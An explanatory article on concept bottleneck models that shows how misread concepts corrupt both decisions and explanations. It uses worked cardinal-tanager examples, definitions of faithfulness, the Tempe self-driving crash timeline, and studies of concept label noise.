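# How perception errors corrupt concept-based explanations

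## How a system explains itself through concepts

A concept-based explanation accounts for an AI system's decision by naming properties of the input, such as "red plumage" in a photograph or "bone spur" in an x-ray, and showing how they led to the decision. Ordinary image classifiers don't provide such explanations, because they are neural networks that turn pixels into a label through a long series of intermediate numbers, few of which correspond to anything people have a word for. Some researchers in explainable AI therefore build systems that base their decisions on a layer of named concepts. The best-known design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM), in which one component detects the concepts and another uses them to decide. The explanation consists largely of the first component's output, so a detection error corrupts both the explanation and the decision.

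*Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) introduced the design in its present form. Systems for recognising faces and animals had predicted attributes first and then identities as early as 2009, but neural networks that went straight from pixels to answer soon became more accurate. Koh and colleagues showed that such a network can be turned into a CBM with little effort, by resizing one layer to have one unit per concept and adding a training penalty that pushes each unit's output towards the label for its concept. They tested this by grading osteoarthritis in 36,369 knee x-rays using 10 clinical concepts, and by identifying 200 species of bird using 112 visual attributes.

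### The extractor and the head

Male northern cardinals and male scarlet tanagers, for example, are both bright red. According to All About Birds' *Northern Cardinal Similar Species Comparison*, the breeding male tanager has black wings and a black tail, and lacks the cardinal's crest, black mask and conical bill.

A CBM for telling the two apart has a concept extractor g and a head f. The extractor takes a photograph x and returns a list of scores ĉ = g(x), one for each concept. The head takes only these scores, not the photograph, and returns the decision ŷ = f(ĉ). The whole system is therefore ŷ = f(g(x)). Without hats, c and y stand for the true concept values and the true species.

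Suppose the extractor returns 0.97 for "red plumage", 0.92 for "crest", 0.88 for "black mask" and 0.05 for "black wings". The head computes 3 × crest + 2 × black mask − 4 × black wings and answers "cardinal" if the total is above zero. Red plumage gets no weight because it does not distinguish the two males. The total is 2.76 + 1.76 − 0.20 = 4.32, so the system answers "cardinal". The sum is also its explanation, showing that the crest contributed most, the mask contributed somewhat less, and the wings barely lowered the total.

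Designers usually keep the head linear so that anyone can check this arithmetic. Users can't check the extractor in the same way, because it is normally a deep network, as opaque as the classifiers that CBMs were meant to improve on, and they see only its scores. Koh and colleagues therefore measure both task accuracy, which is how often the system names the right species, and concept accuracy, which is how often the extractor's scores match the true concept values.

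### Where the concept labels come from

To train an extractor, someone has to supply the values of c. Radiologists supplied them for the knee x-rays. For birds, the standard source is a dataset usually called CUB, which Wah, Branson and colleagues (2011) released for research on fine-grained recognition in *The Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 Dataset*. It contains 11,788 photographs from Flickr, with about 60 for most species. Wah and colleagues drew up 312 yes-or-no attributes in 28 groups using an online bird identification tool (belly colour has 15 options), and workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, labelled every image.

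These labels are rough because a single worker with no expertise in birds supplied each one, and two workers could disagree about whether a belly was "red" or "rufous". Koh and colleagues dealt with this by taking a majority vote within each species. If more than half of the crow photographs had the label "black wings", every crow photograph got that label. The researchers then dropped attributes present in fewer than 10 species, which left 112. Later experiments often reuse this cleaned version.

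Because of the vote, the labels describe a species rather than the individual bird in the picture. USGS's *Scarlet tanager* describes the female as having yellow underparts and an olive back, but her photograph carries whatever labels the majority of tanager pictures received. Caltech also warns on the dataset's page that its images overlap with ImageNet, the large photo collection on which many vision networks are first trained. Koh and colleagues started their bird extractor from such a network, so some of their test photographs may already have been in its training data.

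Detailed concept labels are expensive, and most datasets have none. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) takes labels from a separate dataset instead. Its post-hoc CBM starts with a trained network, which stays fixed. For each concept, the method takes images that show it and images that do not (50 pairs in the paper's experiments), and fits a linear boundary between the two groups in the network's internal representation. The concept's vector is the direction perpendicular to that boundary. A new image's score for the concept measures how far its representation lies along that vector, and a sparse linear head learns to classify images from these scores. Using only eight skin-lesion concepts from another dataset, the post-hoc CBM distinguished malignant from benign lesions almost as well as the original network, scoring 0.947 against 0.963 on a scale where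 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance.

This works only if the fixed network already encodes the concept in a form that a straight boundary can pick out, which is not guaranteed. When Koh and colleagues fitted linear probes to an ordinary bird classifier, the probes got about 9% of concept values wrong, compared with about 3% for extractors trained directly on the concepts.

A vision–language model can replace the human labels altogether. The usual choice is CLIP, which maps images and text into a common space where a photograph and a fitting description lie close together. Oikarinen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, automated the whole procedure:

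1. The language model GPT-3 lists features that are important for recognising each class.
2. Filters remove phrases that are too long, nearly duplicate one another, come too close to the name of a class, or match none of the training images well.
3. A new layer on top of an existing network learns to make each unit's activation rise and fall with CLIP's score for the match between image and phrase. Units that follow CLIP too loosely on validation images drop out.
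4. A sparse linear head learns to classify from the units that remain.

On CUB this produced 211 concepts and an accuracy of 74.3%, against 76.7% for the ordinary network. However, the quality check in the third step compares a unit with CLIP, and no person confirms that CLIP is right about crests. Yuksekgonul and colleagues, who also tried CLIP as a source of concepts, found it less reliable for specialised ones such as the "blue whitish veil" of some melanomas. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, a study from November 2026, treats CLIP's labels as noisy, and its experiments also delete up to 97% of them to imitate the incomplete labelling found in practice.

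### Training the two parts

Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training the extractor and the head. In the table below, ConceptLoss penalizes the distance between predicted and true concepts, and TaskLoss penalizes the distance between predicted and true answers.

| Regime | What the extractor g minimises | What the head f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | TaskLoss(f(c), y) |
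| Sequential | ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y), with g already fixed |
| Joint | TaskLoss(f(g(x)), y) + λ · ConceptLoss(g(x), c) | the same sum, at the same time |

In independent training, the head learns from true concept values and receives the extractor's imperfect scores only when the system is in use. Sequential training lets the head adapt to the errors in those scores. Joint training also lets the extractor adapt to the head, and the number λ sets how much weight concept accuracy gets relative to the accuracy of the final answer. When λ = 0, training doesn't make the units match the concepts they are named after, so the system is an ordinary network.

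On CUB, the joint model misidentified 19.9% of birds, the independent model 24.0% and the sequential model 24.3%, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network. Joint training recovered most of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck, and concept error stayed near 3% under all three training methods. Koh and colleagues attribute the gain to the joint model's ability to adjust the concepts to suit the task. That flexibility improves accuracy, but it is also a reason to examine the explanations more closely, because a concept score that has shifted to suit the task may no longer measure quite what its label describes.

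Designers also choose whether the head receives soft or hard concepts. Soft concepts are real numbers, such as a probability of 0.92 for "crest" or the unbounded value (the logit) from which the extractor computes that probability. Hard concepts are yes or no, so 0.92 becomes 1. Rounding discards the extractor's uncertainty, which can help the head. But soft scores can also carry other information about the species. Two photographs scoring 0.92 and 0.71 both count as crested, but if the difference between their scores happens to carry such information, the head can use it. Researchers call this leakage. Papers often define "hard" and "soft" by the training regime as well. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025), for instance, reserves "hard CBM" for independently trained models with binary concepts and "soft CBM" for jointly trained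 models that pass on probabilities.

Two extensions give the head more information. In *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022), each concept has one vector for its presence and one for its absence, and the head receives a mixture of the two, weighted by the predicted probability. The second extension, a side channel, is a path from the input to the decision that bypasses the concepts, usually to supply information that the task needs and the concept set lacks.

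Designs now vary widely. Knab, Steinmann and colleagues (2026), in *What's in the Bottle?*, surveyed more than 100 papers on CBMs and related methods, of which 2 date from 2020 and 50 from 2025. More than 80% deal only with images, though there are CBMs for text, video, time series and protein design. Soft scores and linear heads are the most common choices, no training regime has become standard, and recent work increasingly uses large pretrained models both to choose concepts and to detect them. Knab and colleagues also criticise the field's dependence on CUB, citing its annotation biases and limited complexity. Notation varies between papers, and Yuksekgonul and colleagues write f for the fixed network and g for the head, the reverse of the usage here.

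### Interventions

Much of the early interest in CBMs came from interventions, in which a user replaces a predicted concept value with another, usually the true one, and the system recomputes the decision. For example, the extractor might return 0.40 for "crest", 0.50 for "black mask" and 0.85 for "black wings" when shown a cardinal in deep shade. The head's total is then 1.2 + 1.0 − 3.4 = −1.2, and the system outputs "tanager". A user who can see that the wings are only in shadow can set "black wings" to 0, even without knowing the species. This raises the total to 2.2 and changes the output to "cardinal".

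The same operation yields counterfactual explanations, such as that the system would have answered "cardinal" if the score for black wings had been low. A person can also use it to supply information that the system never extracted. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) gives the example of a radiologist who tells the system about a bone spur before it has processed the x-ray, which would be very hard to convey by altering pixels. An ordinary network has no comparable place to enter a correction. Even where a probe can find a concept among the network's activations, it is unclear how to change that concept alone.

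Koh and colleagues state explicitly that an intervention changes only a number inside the model. Their experiments show how the head responds to a different score for joint-space narrowing, not what would happen to the patient if the joint space were wider.

In those experiments, correcting just two of the ten x-ray concepts cut the typical error from above 0.4 of a grade to about 0.3. The gains on CUB were also substantial but took more corrections, which the experimenters made in groups, so that one answer about wing colour settled every wing-colour attribute. Independently trained models benefited most, as expected, because their heads had learned from true concept values. However, the corrections came from the dataset's labels rather than from people. Koh and colleagues call the bird results optimistic because the tests assumed that experts never misread a concept and that all members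 of a species look alike. Six years later, Knab and colleagues found that systematic tests with real users were still scarce.

When Koh and colleagues trained a joint x-ray model with very little weight on the concepts (λ = 0.01), replacing its predicted concept scores with the true values made the grades slightly worse. The head had learned to use scores that didn't match the meaning of their labels, so the true values disrupted it. For this reason, Espinosa Zarlenga treats a model's response to such interventions as a practical test of whether it uses its concepts properly, alongside task accuracy and concept accuracy.

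Koh and colleagues state that interventions are valid to the extent that predicted concepts align with true ones. They estimate that alignment by concept accuracy on held-out data, but concede in a footnote that an extractor relying on spurious correlations can still score well if the held-out data share them. Parisini and colleagues write that the explainability of these models depends on the learned concepts matching the human ones, and that in general they do not match. In the cardinal example, the method assumes that the number named "crest" is high because the bird has a crest, and that the head uses that number as information about a crest.

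## An explanation can be faithful to the system and false about the world

When a CBM classifies a bird as a cardinal and its explanation lists a crest as the main reason, the explanation can be wrong in two ways. The bird may have no crest, or the classification head may not have relied on the crest score as the explanation implies. Some researchers call an explanation "faithful" if it avoids the first error, some if it avoids the second, and some only if it avoids both. Two papers that report faithful explanations may therefore have measured different things.

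### Three standards

Concept accuracy, as before, is how often the extractor's readings match the true concept values.

Faithfulness is how well an explanation describes the computation that produced the decision. If the extractor returned 0.9 for "crest" and the head multiplied that score by the concept's weight, an explanation that lists this product is faithful even if the bird in the photograph has no crest.

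Concept alignment is whether a score tracks the concept it is named after, on the data the system is used on. It concerns the score's behaviour over many inputs, so one misreading doesn't rule it out. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) make a general version of this point in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*. Using criteria from earlier work by Harding, they say a pattern of activations represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses that information, and the pattern can also misrepresent the property. By these criteria, a crest score that is sometimes high for a crestless bird can still represent crests.

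High concept accuracy is only partial evidence of alignment, since an extractor that relies on a spurious cue can still score well on test data that contain the same cue. The species-level labels in CUB can also fail to match what an image shows. Bogani, Debole and colleagues (2026), in *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*, give the example of a bird photographed from behind that still carries the label for a striped breast. An extractor that correctly finds no stripes in that picture is scored as wrong.

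### Competing definitions of faithfulness

The most widely used definition of faithfulness comes from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020). They define it as how accurately an interpretation reflects "the true reasoning process of the model", and contrast it with plausibility, which is how convincing the interpretation is to people. In their example, a separate text generator that learns from human-written explanations can produce convincing reasons for a model's decision, with no guarantee that those reasons played any part in the decision.

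An explanation can be true of the input and still be unfaithful. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023), which covers systems that combine images and text, notes that this happens when the model reached the same conclusion in a different way. Suppose a photograph shows a crested cardinal, but the head based its prediction only on the wings. "Cardinal, because of the crest" would then describe the bird correctly but misstate how the system classified it.

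Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, adopt Jacovi and Goldberg's definition for CBMs and add the conditions that the system must detect its concepts accurately and that the concept scores must be free of leakage. The accuracy condition doesn't follow from the definition, because a list of contributions can describe exactly what the head did with a wrong concept score. The condition makes more sense if "because of the crest" describes the bird, which is how most people would take it. But "unfaithful" then covers both a bad description of the system and a good description of a system that made a mistake, and these need different fixes. Their experiments do measure detection error and leakage separately.

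Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, apply the word to the extractor instead of the explanation. They write f for the fixed network of a post-hoc CBM and π for the concept layer added to it, which has adjustable parameters θ. Their Definition 1 counts the layer as faithful if its parameters minimise

E[ L(π(f(x)), c) ],

the expected loss between predicted and true concepts, over inputs from the task for which people will use the system. Neither the head nor any explanation appears in the formula. In the terms used here, it defines concept alignment, and Schmalwasser and colleagues say themselves that it differs from the notions of faithfulness in research on leakage.

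Under their definition, a layer is faithful if it reaches the smallest achievable loss, which need not be zero. An ideal layer returns the expected value of the concept given the image, so for a bird with its head behind a leaf it might return 0.4 for "crest". It can therefore be faithful while missing some crests. The formula also treats the network as fixed. If that network barely encodes crests, even the best layer on top of it will detect them poorly, yet that layer would still be faithful if the formula is taken literally.

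Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness to the system. Behavioural faithfulness requires only that the explanation and the model produce the same outputs. Explanatory faithfulness also requires the intermediate steps to match, which means that for inputs from a given distribution, the values the explanation assigns to each layer must be close to the model's actual activations there.

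Suppose a small head computes 2 × crest − 2 × black wings and answers "cardinal" when the result is positive. For typical male cardinals and scarlet tanagers, the rule "cardinal if it has a crest" gives the same answers as the head, so it is behaviourally faithful. But it isn't explanatorily faithful, because it omits the black wings, which the head weights as heavily as the crest.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote their definition for mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reconstruct a network's internal algorithm, and they treat concept-based methods as a separate field. By their stricter standard, a CBM's list of contributions is faithful only for the last step, because it matches what the head computed but leaves out the extractor's layers.

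Anyone can check the faithfulness of that last step by multiplying scores by weights. Most explanations of AI systems can't be checked this way. According to *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), researchers who study language models have to assess faithfulness through proxies that rest on different assumptions, and their conclusions can vary with the task and the model. The thesis calls faithfulness an open validation problem.

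### How a misreading reaches the decision

The two-concept head is simple enough for us to trace an error all the way through it. The bird is now a male scarlet tanager, so the true values are 0 for "crest" and 1 for "black wings".

| Readings | Contribution of crest | Contribution of black wings | Score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True values: crest 0, black wings 1 | 0 | −2 | −2 | tanager |
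| Crest 0.9, black wings 0.2 | +1.8 | −0.4 | 1.4 | cardinal |
| Crest 0.9, black wings 1 | +1.8 | −2 | −0.2 | tanager |

With readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the system answers "cardinal, because of the crest". Both the answer and the reason are false, although the explanation faithfully describes the head's arithmetic. A user who looks up the right species will at least discover that something went wrong.

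The error is harder to catch when the readings are 0.9 for the crest and 1 for the black wings. The answer is correct, so anyone who checks only the answers will count this bird as a success, but the explanation lists a crest as strong evidence for "cardinal", narrowly outweighed by the wings. The margin has also shrunk from 2 to 0.2, and the answer would have changed if the reading for the wings had been below 0.9.

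The same reasoning works for any linear head. Let the correct score be b + Σ wⱼcⱼ, where b is a constant, cⱼ is the true value of concept j and wⱼ is its weight. If the extractor returns cⱼ + eⱼ instead of cⱼ, then

score error = Σ wⱼeⱼ.

Each misreading therefore changes the score by the error times the concept's weight. For the readings of 0.9 and 0.2, the errors are +0.9 and −0.8, so the score changes by 2 × 0.9 + (−2) × (−0.8) = 3.4, from −2 to 1.4.

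Positive and negative errors can cancel in the score, but not in the explanation, which lists each contribution separately, with an error of wⱼeⱼ. Take a bird with neither a crest nor black wings, whose correct score is 0. If the extractor returns 0.9 for both concepts, the contributions are +1.8 and −1.8, so the score is still 0 even though both reasons are false. The absolute errors in the contributions add up to Σ |wⱼeⱼ|, which is never smaller than the absolute error in the score. So if the head is correct and the score is wrong, at least one contribution must be wrong, but contributions can also be wrong when the score is correct.

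For typical birds, however, errors are more likely to add up than to cancel. If scores range from 0 to 1, a tanager's crest score can only be too high, because its true value is 0, and its black-wings score can only be too low, because its true value is 1. Both errors push the total towards "cardinal". Errors can cancel only if the bird is unusual for its species, a concept's weight runs against the species' typical pattern, or the scores have no fixed limits, as with logits.

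The number of wrong readings is a poor guide to the damage they do. Schmalwasser and colleagues tested this with an oracle head, which applies the correct rule from true concepts to classes and so can't adapt to an extractor's mistakes. Each image showed one artificial object with a shape, a colour and a texture. An extractor that had learned its concepts from pictures of several objects got 70% of the readings right, yet the oracle head reached 99% accuracy with its scores. Another extractor, which had learned from visually very different pictures, got 77% of the readings right, but the oracle head reached 21% with its scores. When each extractor was paired with a head trained on its own scores, both systems classified the objects almost perfectly, so task accuracy didn't reveal the difference.

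An explanation can also be wrong about which features are absent. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* explains decisions by subtracting each concept's average probability over the training images from its probability in the current image, then multiplying the difference by the concept's weight. It marks a concept "NOT" if it is less likely than average, and that absence can support a species. For one rose-breasted grosbeak, the two largest contributions were that its belly and its breast did not have a solid pattern. If the extractor overlooks a feature, the feature's supposed absence can appear in such a list as evidence for the species.

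All these results assume a linear head. In a nonlinear head, the effect of a misread crest can depend on the other readings, so there may be no single weight that converts the error into a change in the score.

### How often every reading is right

A standard CBM achieves a concept accuracy of about 95% on the 112 bird attributes in CUB, but each explanation depends on many readings at once. If errors were independent, a 10-concept system with that accuracy would get all its readings right about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰). For all 112 concepts, the figure would be about 0.3% (0.95¹¹²), and the average bird would have between five and six wrong readings. To give half the birds a completely correct set, the extractor would need an accuracy of about 99.4% on each concept.

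People rarely read all 112 values. On the same assumption, an explanation that shows only eight has a 66% chance of containing no misreadings. That estimate is probably too high if the eight are the largest contributions, because a large false reading on a heavily weighted concept is likely to be among them.

In practice, errors are not independent. A shadow that darkens the wings also darkens the throat, and most extractors compute all their scores from one shared set of activations. Concepts also tend to occur together. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of black crowns, which usually come with black throats and black underparts. An extractor that has learned this pattern can get the throat wrong because it got the crown wrong.

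The paper also measures how strongly the concepts in CUB depend on one another, using the probability that a model assigns to a bird's full set of 112 true labels. A standard CBM, which treats the concepts as independent given the image, has an average negative log-likelihood of 16.5, compared with 1.2 for the model that allows for dependence (lower is better). In natural logarithms, these averages correspond to probabilities of about one in 14 million and three in ten. The dataset exaggerates the difference because it gives all birds of a species the same labels, so its 200 species can produce at most 200 different sets, and real birds vary more than that.

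Dependence between concept errors can make things better or worse for the user. With 10 concepts at 95% accuracy each, the share of birds with a completely correct set could be anywhere from 50%, if no two errors fall on the same bird, to 95%, if they all fall on the same birds. In the latter case, every reading for the remaining 5% is false. With 112 concepts, the range is 0 to 95%. Average concept accuracy is the same in all these cases, so it would help if researchers also reported how often the whole set is right.

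The direction of the dependence matters for the decision. For two concepts, the variance of the score error is

w₁² Var(e₁) + w₂² Var(e₂) + 2w₁w₂ Cov(e₁, e₂).

An extractor that confuses tanagers with cardinals tends to overestimate the crest and underestimate the black wings on the same bird, which makes the covariance negative. The weights are 2 and −2, so their product is also negative, which makes the last term positive and means the errors reinforce each other in the score. The resulting explanation is coherent, because a cardinal should have a crest and no black wings, so the errors only become apparent when someone checks the listed concepts against the photograph.

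### The Tempe crash

A fatal road accident shows how false readings can spread through a real system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo SUV running Uber's experimental automated driving system hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) established what the system had recorded in the seconds before the crash.

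The system was divided into stages much like those of a CBM, though it was not one. A perception stage used radar, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and cameras to classify each object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". A later stage predicted the object's path from its class and its tracking history (its earlier positions). The system used the class to assign the object a goal. If it classified an object in a traffic lane as a vehicle, for example, it usually assigned the goal of driving along that lane. It assigned no goal to objects in the class "other" and treated them as stationary.

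Whenever the class changed, the system stopped using the object's tracking history. The table gives the main entries from the NTSB timeline. The last column restates the recorded values in words, as they might have appeared in a log of the system's reasons.

| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path | The reason in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none | A vehicle is outside the car's path. |
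| 5.2 | other | stationary | An unknown object is standing outside the car's path. |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary | A vehicle is standing outside the car's path. |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane | A vehicle is driving in the next lane. |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | along the next lane or stationary | A vehicle is driving in the next lane, or an unknown object is standing there. |
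| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary | A bicycle is standing outside the car's path. |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane | A bicycle is riding in the next lane. |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's path | An unknown object is standing partly in the way, so steer around it. |
| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane | A bicycle is in the way and a collision is imminent. |

The woman was walking across the road the whole time. Until 1.5 seconds before impact, each entry would have faithfully explained why the system carried on, but none described what she was doing.

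The wrong classes distorted the system's predictions in two ways. While a wrong class lasted, the system assigned her the wrong goal, predicting that a "vehicle" or a "bicycle" would continue along its lane. When the class changed, the system lost the sequence of positions that would have shown her sideways movement. This second effect doesn't occur in a linear head, because it processes each input separately.

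Correct classification alone might not have been enough. The system assigned no goal to pedestrians outside a crosswalk, although it could predict a crossing from their observed speed as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians. The NTSB gave three reasons for the wrong predictions: the system never identified her as a pedestrian, it discarded her tracking history when its classification of her changed, and it could not assign the goal of crossing outside a crosswalk. A comparable CBM would have both a misread concept and a badly designed head.

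The accident also had causes other than perception. The system was designed to delay braking for one second after detecting an emergency, and not to brake hard if that would only make an unavoidable collision less severe. The safety operator was streaming a television show on a phone. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity, and it criticised Uber's supervision of its operators and its safety culture.

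The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. But an engineer who read the entries in order could have seen that something was wrong, even without knowing what was on the road, because a vehicle can't become a bicycle within a second or two. A single explanation, such as "a bicycle is riding in the next lane", would not have revealed the problem.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's history when its class changes and to allow for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the company then ran the sensor data from the crash through the new version. Uber reported that the new software classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before the original time of impact, predicted her path across the road and began controlled braking with more than 4 seconds left. The new version also included other changes,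 so the simulation can't show how much either of these two contributed.

### Debugging a decision and being subject to one

Whether a faithful report of a misperception is a good explanation depends on what someone needs it for. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) lists several purposes that explanations serve among people, including assigning blame to a particular component and justifying a decision to someone else. A report that the system relied on a crest that isn't there is good for assigning blame but bad for justifying the decision.

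The explanation is good for debugging the system. An engineer who sees a contribution of +1.8 for "crest" and a photograph of a crestless bird knows that the extractor made the error and the head handled its output correctly. Leaving out the crest would make the list more accurate about the bird but hide the error. The Tempe investigators found the discarded tracking history through the same kind of record. The explanation doesn't show why the extractor returned 0.9, but it narrows the search to the extractor.

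Correcting a concept reading works only if someone notices that it is false. Bogani and colleagues tested this in two online studies with a total of 705 participants. In one, participants had to distinguish two species of sparrow. One group saw the system's answer together with six concept readings, which they could change. They changed 33% of the wrong readings and 5% of the right ones, so they were clearly responding to errors, but they left most errors in place. About a third of the group never changed anything. Participants classified 88% of birds correctly when they had changed at least one reading, and 79% when they had changed none. Since they chose when to change a reading, part of that gap may reflect which birds they found easy or how much effort they made.

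The other study asked people to pick out fraudulent emails, using vaguer concepts such as "time pressure". Changing the readings did not improve accuracy, but seeing them seems to have helped people resist the system's mistakes. When the system's answer was wrong, participants who saw concept readings they could not change were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer. This is some evidence that showing people the system's readings helps even when some of them are false.

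A person affected by a decision usually wants to know whether it was justified, and a false reading can't justify it. Suppose a system predicts whether defendants will reoffend, and it records three previous convictions for a defendant who has none. The explanation "High risk, because of three previous convictions" may describe the computation accurately, but it gives the court no good reason to treat the defendant as dangerous.

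The defendant still needs that explanation, because it identifies the error to challenge. A vaguer or more flattering account would hide the error. Jacovi and Goldberg use the same setting, with a judge who believes that an interpretation reflects the model's reasoning, and conclude that a plausible but unfaithful interpretation may be the worst case. A faithful report of a false reading is better, provided the defendant can check the reading and someone has the authority to correct it and rerun the decision. A list of convictions is easy to check, but a bone spur in an x-ray is much harder because the patient would need a second radiologist.

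If the decision is right but one of the reasons is false, as with the tanager that scored −0.2, the affected person may have no complaint about the outcome, but users may still lose confidence in the system. Bogani and colleagues warn that people could discount the correct answers of a CBM that classifies well but often misidentifies concepts, though they did not vary concept accuracy systematically to test this. Some loss of confidence would be reasonable, because a similar error may change the answer for another bird.

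Much of the confusion comes from the word "because". "The system answered 'cardinal' because the bird has a crest" is false if the bird has no crest, even if it accurately reflects the head's weights. "The system answered 'cardinal' because its crest score was 0.9" would still be true. Engineers usually take the first sentence to mean the second. A defendant or a patient has no reason to read it that way, so an explanation meant for them should present each concept as the system's reading and show the evidence they need to check it.

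## When the extractor learns the wrong concept

An extractor that learned a concept from bad examples can misread every photograph of a certain kind, whereas a shadow may make it misread just one. Annotators may have mislabelled images at random, or a labelling program may have made the same mistake throughout, such as marking a boat wherever there was water. The labels can also be correct but belong to pictures that look very different from the ones people later give the system. These causes differ in how much harm they do and in whether that harm shows up as a drop in task accuracy.

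### Random label noise

In *An Analysis of Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park, Mun and colleagues (2025) deliberately corrupted the training labels in two datasets, CUB and AwA2. AwA2 has 37,322 photographs of 50 kinds of animal and 85 yes-or-no attributes. They flipped each concept label independently with a fixed probability of up to 40%. They also swapped class labels at the same rates, but flipping concept labels alone caused nearly all the damage. The extractor was a deep image network pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned on the noisy labels, and the head was linear. In the main experiments, they trained the two parts independently. The results for CUB were as follows.

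| Labels flipped | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Task accuracy after correcting every concept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 96.5% | 74.3% | 99.8% |
| 10% | 93.8% | 57.7% | 98.4% |
| 20% | 91.6% | 50.3% | 95.7% |
| 30% | 89.1% | 23.3% | 89.4% |
| 40% | 85.4% | 4.0% | 53.1% |

Concept accuracy fell by only 11 points, but the share of birds the system identified correctly fell from three in four to one in 25. The concept alignment score, which measures how well the network's internal representations match the true concepts, fell from 84.3% to 58.4%.

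The last column shows that label noise damaged the head as well as the extractor. The head at 40% noise misclassified almost half the birds even with every concept set to its true value, because it had learned from corrupted labels, so a user can't fix these errors by correcting concept readings by hand.

Label noise damaged the readings of some concepts much more than others. Park and colleagues call a concept "susceptible" if its accuracy falls by more than the average, and about 23% of concepts met that definition. At 40% noise, the extractor read the susceptible concepts correctly 39.6% of the time and the others 98.6% of the time. Since 39.6% is worse than a coin toss, the random label errors had made readings of the susceptible concepts systematically wrong, not just unreliable.

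Ambiguous or rare concepts may be more susceptible. Suppose 5% of bird images show a certain feature. After 40% of the labels flip, 3% of all images are correctly marked as showing it and 38% are wrongly marked, so only about one positive label in 14 is right. If half the images showed the feature, 60% of the positive labels would still be right.

The susceptible concepts also mattered most to the decision. For 189 of the 200 species, the five concepts with the largest weights in a cleanly trained head all belonged to the susceptible group. An error changes a linear head's score in proportion to the concept's weight, which helps explain how a modest loss of concept accuracy could ruin the classification. The head's weights also changed under noise. For Le Conte's sparrow, "grey back" was among the most important concepts in the clean model. At 40% noise it had almost no weight, and "rufous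 upperparts" and "orange upper tail" were among the most influential concepts.

### Two remedies and their limits

The first remedy that Park and colleagues tested is sharpness-aware minimization, which changes how the network trains. Ordinary training looks for weights w with a low loss L. The sharpness-aware method looks for weights whose loss stays low even after the worst small change ε to them:

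min over w of the max over ‖ε‖ ≤ ρ of L(w + ε),

where ρ limits the size of the change. The idea is that a solution that tolerates small changes is less likely to depend on individual wrong labels. On CUB, this raised task accuracy from 50.3% to 54.2% at 20% noise, and from 4.0% to 5.0% at 40%. It also raised accuracy by 4.7 points with no added noise at all, so much of the benefit may have little to do with noise.

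The second remedy is for a person to correct a few concepts while the system is in use, starting with those whose predicted probabilities are closest to 0.5. At 20% noise, five corrections, together with sharpness-aware training, brought accuracy to 75.2%, slightly above that of the clean model without corrections. At 40% noise, even ten corrections brought it only to 12.4%.

Uncertainty is an imperfect guide to which readings need correcting. Among susceptible concepts, its correlation with the loss of accuracy was between 0.30 and 0.41, and confidently wrong readings are among the last to be corrected. The theoretical argument for this remedy also assumes that the head gives all concepts roughly equal weight, but the same study found that noise did the most damage to heavily weighted ones. The corrections also have to be right. When the researchers deliberately entered wrong values, models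 trained on clean labels tolerated a few of them, but models trained on noisy labels lost considerably more accuracy.

Joint training preserves much of the model's task accuracy but makes its explanations less accurate, so it looks like a third remedy only if one checks just the final answers. At 40% noise, the joint model still identified 50.1% of birds, but its concept accuracy was 57.3%. *Concepts Worth Having* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2026) reports that only about 20% of the concept values in CUB are positive, so an extractor that marked every feature absent would be right about 80% of the time, more often than the joint model.

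### Why consistent errors do not average out

Schmalwasser and colleagues worked out when the linear concept layer of a post-hoc CBM can recover from wrong labels. Let aⱼ be the network's j-th activation for an image, c the true value of a concept, c̃ its label in the training data, and ĉ the layer's prediction. E is the average over all images from the task.

1. For the usual training losses, the slope of the loss with respect to the weight on activation j is proportional to E[(ĉ − c̃)aⱼ], the average of the prediction error times the activation.
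2. Training stops when every slope is zero, so E[(ĉ − c̃)aⱼ] = 0 for every j. The loss is convex in this setting, which means that this point is its minimum.
3. If the true values replaced the labels, the slope at the same point would be E[(ĉ − c)aⱼ]. Adding and subtracting c̃ turns this into E[(ĉ − c̃)aⱼ] + E[(c̃ − c)aⱼ].
4. The first term is zero by step 2, which leaves only the second.

The trained layer is therefore also the best layer for the true concept if, and only if,

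E[(c̃ − c)aⱼ] = 0 for every activation j.

This holds when the labels are all correct, or when their errors average to zero against every activation. A labelling program that reports a boat wherever it detects the texture of water meets neither condition, because its errors all fall on images with the same activations.

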